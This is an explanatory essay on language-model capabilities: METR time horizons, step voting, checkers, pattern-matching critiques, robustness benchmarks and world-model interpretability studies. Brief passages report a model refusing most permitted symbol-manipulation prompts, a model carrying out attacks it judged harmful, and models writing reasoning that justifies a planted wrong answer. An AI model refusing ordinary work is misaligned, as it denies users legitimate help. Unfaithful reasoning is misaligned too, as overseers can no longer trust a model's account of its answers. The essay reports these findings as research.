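The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the exact number literally. The interval is wide because agents could complete nearly all the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

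METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

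### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)), whatever the risk. METR originally put GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about 5.5 times the 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes given in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

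Differences between tasks of the same length can increase the ratio in this way. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 0.1 per cent risk of failure for each minute of human time, and the other half a 4 per cent risk. Average success falls below 80 per cent at about 12 minutes, mainly because many of the difficult tasks fail. It does not reach 50 per cent until about 67 minutes, because most of the easy tasks still succeed. The ratio is 5.6, even though the risk per minute within each task is constant.

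Repeated runs show that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60 per cent predicted by a model that treats runs as independent. An agent with a two-hour horizon thus succeeds reliably on some two-hour tasks and fails consistently on others, so its pass^k would be far higher than 0.5ᵏ.

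How long a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for these systems, so in that range a small change in success rate shifts the horizon a lot. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon is in that range, so the ratio of 5.5 is less exact than it looks.

The gap appears to be even wider in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents perform in the company's own research. The agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's trend, and his figures imply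 an 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI of about 12 minutes. Together, the two reports suggest a ratio of around ten. As Naam discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and even a modest share of impossible tasks would shorten the 80 per cent horizon drastically.

### Voting on every step

Since small gains per step matter so much, one can try to buy them with extra computation. Suppose software asks a model for each step three times, in separate calls, and keeps the answer that at least two calls give. The step is then right with probability

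p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.99 this is 0.9997, which raises the 50 per cent horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300 with three times as many calls. The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. The next table shows what happens if some errors are common to all three calls because the model misreads the situation the same way each time.

| Share of errors common to all three calls | Errors left after the vote | Steps at 50% success |
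|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 2,326 |
| One in ten | 0.12% | 558 |
| Half | 0.51% | 136 |
| All | 1.00% | 69 |

More votes would not help much. If one error in ten is shared, the horizon could not exceed 693 steps even with a thousand calls per step.

The vote also has to happen at each step. If a model completes a whole task half the time, and its failed runs agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote over three runs will still be right only half the time. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on whole sums only slightly increased the length of the sums a model could complete.

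Meyerson and colleagues carried step-by-step voting furthest in 2025, with a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves, which requires 20 disks. As Pushkin and Abbé describe the method, a separate call made each move, and the software discarded suspicious-looking replies and kept collecting votes until one move was ahead of the others by a fixed margin, k. If there is one tempting wrong answer and the votes are independent, it wins with probability

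(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one step in 970,000 goes wrong, compared with one in 3,400 for a simple majority of three. The average number of calls per step is almost the same, about 3.06 instead of 3, because the software makes extra calls only when the earlier ones disagree.

Splitting the work into separate calls also helps because each call receives the current position but none of the earlier moves, so the model has no past mistakes to imitate. This works for the Tower of Hanoi because the next move depends only on the position of the disks. METR doesn't count work that splits this easily as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, while a typical long task is debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

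### Moves that defeat a vote

A vote strengthens whichever answer is more common. If a model gets a certain move right only 40 per cent of the time and always makes the same error when it is wrong, a majority vote over three attempts is right 35 per cent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé show this effect in Checkers Jumping, where they compared voting on isolated moves with their own method, LEAD.

| Model | Pieces on each side | Moves needed | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
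|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces but nearly always solved the longer one with 16, so length alone cannot explain the result. Isolating each call makes errors worse, because a model given only the current position cannot detect that the previous move was wrong, and nothing later corrects it.

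LEAD restores some of the model's context. The software first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the replies agree. If they differ, the model plays eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. The software discards any sequence that contradicts an accepted move, then takes a vote among the rest. Playing ahead can expose a bad move through the contradictions that follow it. Playing ahead also uses self-conditioning, which helps the model when the history is correct. Once GPT-5.2 got the first move of a sequence right, it tended to get the later ones right.

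LEAD prevents errors more than it recovers from them, since it never takes back an accepted move. If the first replies all give the same wrong move, the software accepts it without looking ahead. Agents that run their own code can do better. For example, models trained with an interpreter rewrote programs after its error messages alerted them to mistakes. If a model notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

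### When a checker supplies the reliability

A test suite or a proof checker can reject a wrong step no matter how confident the model was. With a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, the model needs only a nonzero chance of being right. If that chance is 10 per cent, at least one of 44 independent attempts will succeed 99 per cent of the time. The exponential decay in LeCun's formula disappears because no wrong step enters the context. Mathematicians have accepted long AI-written proofs of open problems on this basis, without having to trust the model.

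Real checkers miss some errors, and the share of accepted steps that are wrong depends on how good the model is. Suppose a test passes one in a hundred faulty steps, and the model tries again after each rejection. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, about one accepted step in 10,000 is wrong, and the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 6,900 steps. If the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, about half of the accepted steps are wrong, because each retry is likely to produce another faulty step that the test could miss.

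A proof checker misses almost no errors in the reasoning, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Some actions are also impossible to check in advance. An agent can run a program in a closed environment and discard it, but if the agent refunds the wrong customer, the money has already been sent by the time the complaint arrives.

The reliability of a checked system is therefore weak evidence that its model understands the task in the functional sense, because much of the judgement about what counts as correct comes from whoever wrote the test. It does show that the model can search, since the model still has to find something that passes, and random guessing would never do that for a long proof.

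Recent progress has also been greater on tasks whose results can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where software can check the result. Models did worse on work that depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

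## The view that models only match patterns in text

Many critics think language models understand nothing they write and only continue patterns found in text. Even when a proof checker shows that a model's proof is correct, it doesn't show that the model understood the proof. The critics' view combines at least four arguments, which concern different senses of understanding and lead to different predictions about what models can do.

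### Four arguments

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back answers that read like a native speaker's, without knowing what any of the characters mean. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and become the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese.

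Searle assumes that the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers. His argument therefore predicts no difference in behaviour between a system that understands and one that doesn't, so no test score can count for or against it. His sense of "understanding" is the closest in this debate to conscious comprehension.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. In their story, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk well, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make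 a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never come across sticks or bears. The story applies Harnad's grounding problem to language models. Bender and Koller expect the octopus, unlike the Chinese room, to fail in new situations where a good answer depends on how things behave and not just on how people talk about them.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the environmental and social harms of large models. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. It argues that a model's apparent coherence is poor evidence of understanding, because people read intentions into fluent text. If this is right, models should produce fluent text that follows the training data, including its biases,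 whether or not the text is true.

Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word but also write text found nowhere in their training data. Models therefore do more than repeat text as a parrot would, though new text can still be stitched together from pieces of old text. The stronger version of the criticism is that models succeed only on cases similar to their training examples.

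McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the training task instead of from meaning. They compare language models to the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and gives people back pain now that they walk on two. Similarly, a network trained to predict internet text should keep traces of that training when it is used for something else. They predict that it will do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. This prediction is precise enough to test, though confirming it would not show that a model understands nothing.

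### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence shifted by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

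| Task | What varied | GPT-4, more likely case | GPT-4, less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variety is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Bayes' rule shows how such errors could arise:

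P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(answer) × P(coded text | answer)

For a program that decodes letter by letter, the last factor is zero for every wrong answer, so how common the right answer is makes no difference. Suppose instead that a model decodes unreliably, and the coded text favours the right word over a wrong one by only 4 to 1. If the right word is also ten times as common in that position, the odds in its favour are 40 to 1. If it is a tenth as common, the odds are 4 to 10, and the model will usually write the wrong word. But if the coded text favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, the model would choose it 99 per cent of the time even if it were a tenth as common. A model should therefore become less sensitive to the probability of the answer as it gets better at the task.

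Results for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, partly fit this view. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. But it did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, and a difference reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words, the rarer version of that task, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent), but needed far more tokens.

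McCoy and colleagues suggest running code as one remedy. A program that undoes a shift of 12 differs from one that undoes a shift of 13 by a single number, and the interpreter runs either one correctly, however unlikely the decoded sentence is. A model with an interpreter could therefore avoid these errors if it writes the program instead of decoding the text itself.

### Altered school problems

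GSM8K is a popular public collection of school mathematics problems, so models may have seen the answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, and others with a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

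In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
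| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They also mention Searle's Chinese room, but that argument gives no reason to expect errors such as a wrong count of kiwis.

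The results with new names and numbers only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-4o's score barely changed. o1-preview's score fell by 3.3 points, but this could be chance, because a score of 96 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, allowing for differences in difficulty between questions, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

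The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of those eight models. In Microsoft's Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote programs instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose drop they could explain solely by patterns learned in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences they found would not be significant under another common choice of statistical test.

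The irrelevant remarks lowered scores by far more than chance could explain, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest them. One defence of the models is that school problems rarely contain useless facts. When a question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, a pupil might also wrongly leave out the donated items. This defence is less convincing for the question about kiwis, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. Showing several models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, did not improve their accuracy, though some weaker models did much better with these examples.

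### Retests on newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested later models, though not the newest, on the same 100 problems. Adding irrelevant sentences hardly affected the stronger models. On a measure that gives more weight to larger changes in the text, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0.98 on the original problems to 0.97 with the added sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.94 to 0.95. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. Another language model had first checked that the added sentences were irrelevant, which may have excluded some of the most misleading ones.

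All three of these models did badly on a different change, in which the problem rested on an impossible premise. They pointed out the impossibility only 7 to 8 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly carried out the arithmetic. The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, although the models noticed missing information more than 90 per cent of the time with the same prompt. The much weaker Phi-4-mini recognised 47 per cent of the impossible premises, so skill at solving the problems did not help models notice that a problem made no sense. This is close to what would be expected if the parrot argument were right, since the models carried out a familiar calculation even when it no longer described a possible situation.

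Tests of models released around the start of 2026 gave mixed results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53 and 47 per cent for two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to answer most prompts that involved manipulating symbols, which should not be counted as failed reasoning.

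*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1 per cent of the time on the original inputs, but its accuracy fell by 19.5 points when the inputs changed. The changed inputs were not simply harder, since Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on them. GPT-5.2 may have relied partly on familiarity with this public test, because a system that followed each program step by step would not have lost so much accuracy.

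In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode by an average of 0.147, the largest drop among the leading systems tested. School mathematics was affected most. Typing errors can make a problem harder for people too, so this result is weaker evidence of pattern matching than the results with changed program inputs.

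GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did mostly well on altered competition problems, which all these models should fail if prediction from text could produce only shallow matching. The view is therefore hard to maintain as a general claim, but it is often still right about how particular models handle particular tasks.

### Correct definitions, wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use the concepts they define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and then correctly said so.

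The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they often failed to recognise examples of it, write new ones or edit existing ones.

In the paper's main argument, a short test works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. For example, a person who explains rhyme correctly can nearly always find a rhyme. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can pass the same test and still be unable to use the concept. A high score would then be weak evidence of functional understanding.

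People also fail to apply rules they know. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people accepted invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable, and language models made similar errors on the same kinds of problem. But most people would not make GPT-4o's mistake with rhyme. The models in the Potemkin experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The gap between knowing a rule and applying it remains, though. In AISI's 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it said would be harmful when asked about them separately.

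### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Altered school problems test whether a model can do familiar mathematics in an unfamiliar form. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are a harder test of the pattern-matching view, because nobody had written down the answers.

One of them concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. It consists of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Over several decades, researchers had found methods that need only about 1.31ⁿ steps, which still grows exponentially but is roughly 500 billion for 100 variables.

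The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(δn) steps. Refuting it requires an algorithm that runs in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Such an algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps for every positive δ. It may still take more steps than any polynomial in n, so the refutation leaves open whether P equals NP.

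OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The Lean proof checker had verified the accompanying proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

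The models could not have copied this refutation from their training data. Many papers had also assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard, so a system biased toward familiar claims would probably have concluded that it was true. The refutation is therefore strong evidence against the idea that models can only restate their training data and the prediction that they must fail on problems without known solutions.

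It does not rule out that the models combined known techniques in a new way. Human mathematicians often do this too, and people usually count it as reasoning. If "pattern matching" includes finding an algorithm that specialists had missed, the term no longer describes a clear limitation, and it is hard to say what result would count against the view.

Part of this success may be due to Lean filtering out failed attempts, but models can produce new results without a checker. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck indicated in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the model had relied on its own reasoning, not on Lean.

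The refutation is weaker evidence against the octopus argument, because the relations between symbols are almost all there is to know in a logic problem, whereas making a weapon out of sticks requires knowing how sticks behave. It doesn't affect the Chinese room argument, because Searle's man could in principle have a rulebook for proving theorems.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026) that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, arguing that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real aim of mathematics. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, not whether the models understand their proofs. A correct proof that no person can explain would fall short of that aim even if the system that wrote it understood every line.

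### Retrieval or reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, accepts the new results but disputes the usual explanation. He thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. He told Quanta Magazine that the text a model writes before its answer is like the mumbling of someone trying to remember something. This text helps the model reach a useful continuation but need not describe how the model got there.

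Several experiments support him on the last point. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal task did not fall. Researchers at New York University found that even strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. In another study, 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps that open models wrote for mathematics problems had very little effect on the models' answers.

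Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) trained models on a task in which the state of a problem changed at each step. A model that answered directly was right 56.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 58.7 per cent for a model that wrote out steps without recording the state, and 97.3 per cent for one that recorded it after every step. When the researchers replaced the recorded state with one from a different problem, models that frequently recorded the state adapted their answers correctly, so their answers did depend on the written steps. Whether written reasoning contributes to the answer therefore depends on what it records and how the model learned to use it.

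Bubeck rejects the criticism more broadly. He calls Apple's earlier results on reasoning models wrong and attributes them to a quirk of training that he says has not affected OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5. He also thinks studying what models can do is more productive than arguing about why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies that to trust models, people need them to be right for the right reasons, especially when answers are hard to check. For example, an airline that uses an agent to issue refunds needs some reason to expect the agent to handle the next unusual request correctly.

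### Whether tools connect words to the world

Millière and Buckner describe two ways to answer the grounding problem without giving models contact with the world beyond text. One draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names. People can refer to Aristotle without having met him because their use of the name goes back through a chain of speakers to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model trained on human writing may belong to the same chain. Kripke, however, required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and it is disputed whether models have such intentions or need them to refer.

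The other answer is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. "Justice" does not name an object that anyone can point at, but text contains plenty of evidence about how it relates to "law" and "fairness". This answer works less well for "hot" or "heavy", which people usually use in connection with what they perceive and do.

Tools bring a model closer to the contact with the world that the octopus lacked. If an agent looks up the temperature in Leiden, the result depends on the weather there, not on what people usually write about it. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning if its training data combined words with suitable information about the world. Their argument would not cover an octopus that could try out different arrangements of sticks and see the results.

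In 1980, Searle considered a similar proposal, to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and motors. He replied that the camera would only pass more symbols into the room, and that the man inside would still not know what they stood for. A language model likewise receives a temperature reading from a tool as more tokens. If Searle's argument is right, tools cannot give a model understanding, however much they improve its answers.

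If grounding depends on what a system's internal states do, its training matters more than whether a tool is connected. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that next-token prediction alone does not give internal states the function of tracking the world, but that post-training can, because it rewards factual accuracy. On this view, adding a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Schüle (2024) disagrees in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, arguing that post-training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its representation of language largely unchanged. He points out that GPT models had similar abilities before post-training. His objection was stronger when post-training was a small final adjustment and seldom rewarded models for results that depend on running code or using tools.

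Even training with such feedback does not guarantee that a model learns about the world. Che and colleagues' household agent improved almost as much when it was rewarded for wrong predictions, and Yang and colleagues' model learned to search the web in response to an irrelevant label. Both models had contact with the world but did not need to use it to earn the reward.

The broken calculator that returns 0 for every product would be a more direct test. A model that only continues the usual pattern after a tool call will report that the 4,817 boxes contain no screws. To reject the result, the model needs to connect the numbers with what they count, or at least apply the rule that the product of two positive numbers can't be zero.

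## The view that models build internal models of what text describes

To reject the broken calculator's zero, a model would need some internal record of the boxes and screws in the question. Many researchers think training on prediction produces such records. Suppose in a story Anna puts her keys in a drawer, her brother moves them to a coat pocket, and a later sentence begins "She found her keys in the". The next word depends on where the keys are, and such stories vary too much for a model to memorise them all. Keeping track of the keys is a compact way to predict the word, so training should favour it. Understanding here means having a world model of this kind.

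The rival explanation is that models learn a long list of correlations, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, call "surface statistics". If models instead represent the situation a text describes, researchers should be able to read the state of that situation from a model's activations, and changing that represented state should change the output to match. The model should also handle unfamiliar cases governed by the same rules.

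### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues tested this with Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

The researchers trained a small GPT network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C5". The researchers gave the network no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 112,000 championship games.

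Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers for linear probes and for more flexible, nonlinear ones.

| Network | Top prediction illegal | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
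| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorising games cannot explain why the network predicts legal moves. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, still only 0.02 per cent of the network's predictions were illegal.

A flexible probe might compute the board itself rather than read one the network had computed. The high error rate on the untrained network makes this unlikely, and an intervention gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state for one square. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They compared the network's resulting predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

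On 1,000 positions from possible games, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Memorised sequences could not have helped with the impossible boards, so the network must have been using its representation of the squares to find legal moves.

That representation was also simpler than it first appeared. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", and the probes were almost perfectly accurate. The network had represented each disc's owner relative to the player about to move. A disc's colour depends on both this and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two facts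 in the way required. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found very similar board representations in larger and more recent language models.

Othello-GPT therefore fits all three predictions. But Othello is a closed world of 64 squares with no hidden information, and it is far easier to track than the situations ordinary text describes.

### Planned rhymes

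*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using circuit tracing. This method breaks the model's activations into features and follows how they influence one another as the model produces an output. In one case, the model was given the first line of a poem, ending with "grab it", and wrote a second line ending with "rabbit".

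When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a line that ended with "habit". The planned word therefore helped determine the words that led up to it, which would not happen if Claude improvised word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

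A planned rhyme represents upcoming text, so it is better evidence of looking ahead than of a model of rabbits. Another experiment is closer to the claim about world models. Claude named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and features for Texas were active as it computed the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Claude had therefore used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, not just an association between "Dallas" and "Austin".

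These are detailed studies of a few prompts in one model. *What's the plan?* (2026) introduces metrics for comparing such planning across language models, and describes circuits similar to those in Haiku. It also cites earlier evidence of planning. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that justifies it, so the answer must have influenced the model before the reasoning began.

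### Directions without a coherent map

Models have been less successful in unfamiliar situations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to give directions through Manhattan. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

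All three networks almost always chose a turn that existed. A linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from their activations, as the first prediction requires. To test whether the networks had a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Both routes can continue in the same ways, so a network with the true map would score 1 for consistency. They also replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones and counted how often it still completed a valid route.

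| Training routes | Intersection readable | Consistency | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two-thirds of them would have no detour (0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67). The first network's success rate of 69 per cent is therefore about what one would expect if a single detour were nearly always enough to make a route fail.

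Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. This map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A few random mistakes could not account for this, because when they added such mistakes to correct directions at the network's own error rate, they got a map much closer to the real one.

Yet this network coped best with detours. It still completed 97 per cent of routes when random turns replaced half of its own, so a network can handle many detours even with an incoherent map. The two networks that failed had learned only from efficient routes, which contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The amount of data cannot fully explain their failure, because the one trained on traffic had about fourteen times as much data as the other and did no better.

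Othello-GPT showed the same contrast. After forced detours, the version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately. Agents trained only on expert demonstrations similarly lack experience with situations that experts rarely reach.

### Orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns a general law like Newton's. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen.

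The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used this law internally should need only a few examples. For the planets of our own solar system, it saw the true force at 1 per cent of the points and predicted the rest poorly.

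In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues used software to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on a mass, not on distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a simpler system that was given the true positions and masses.

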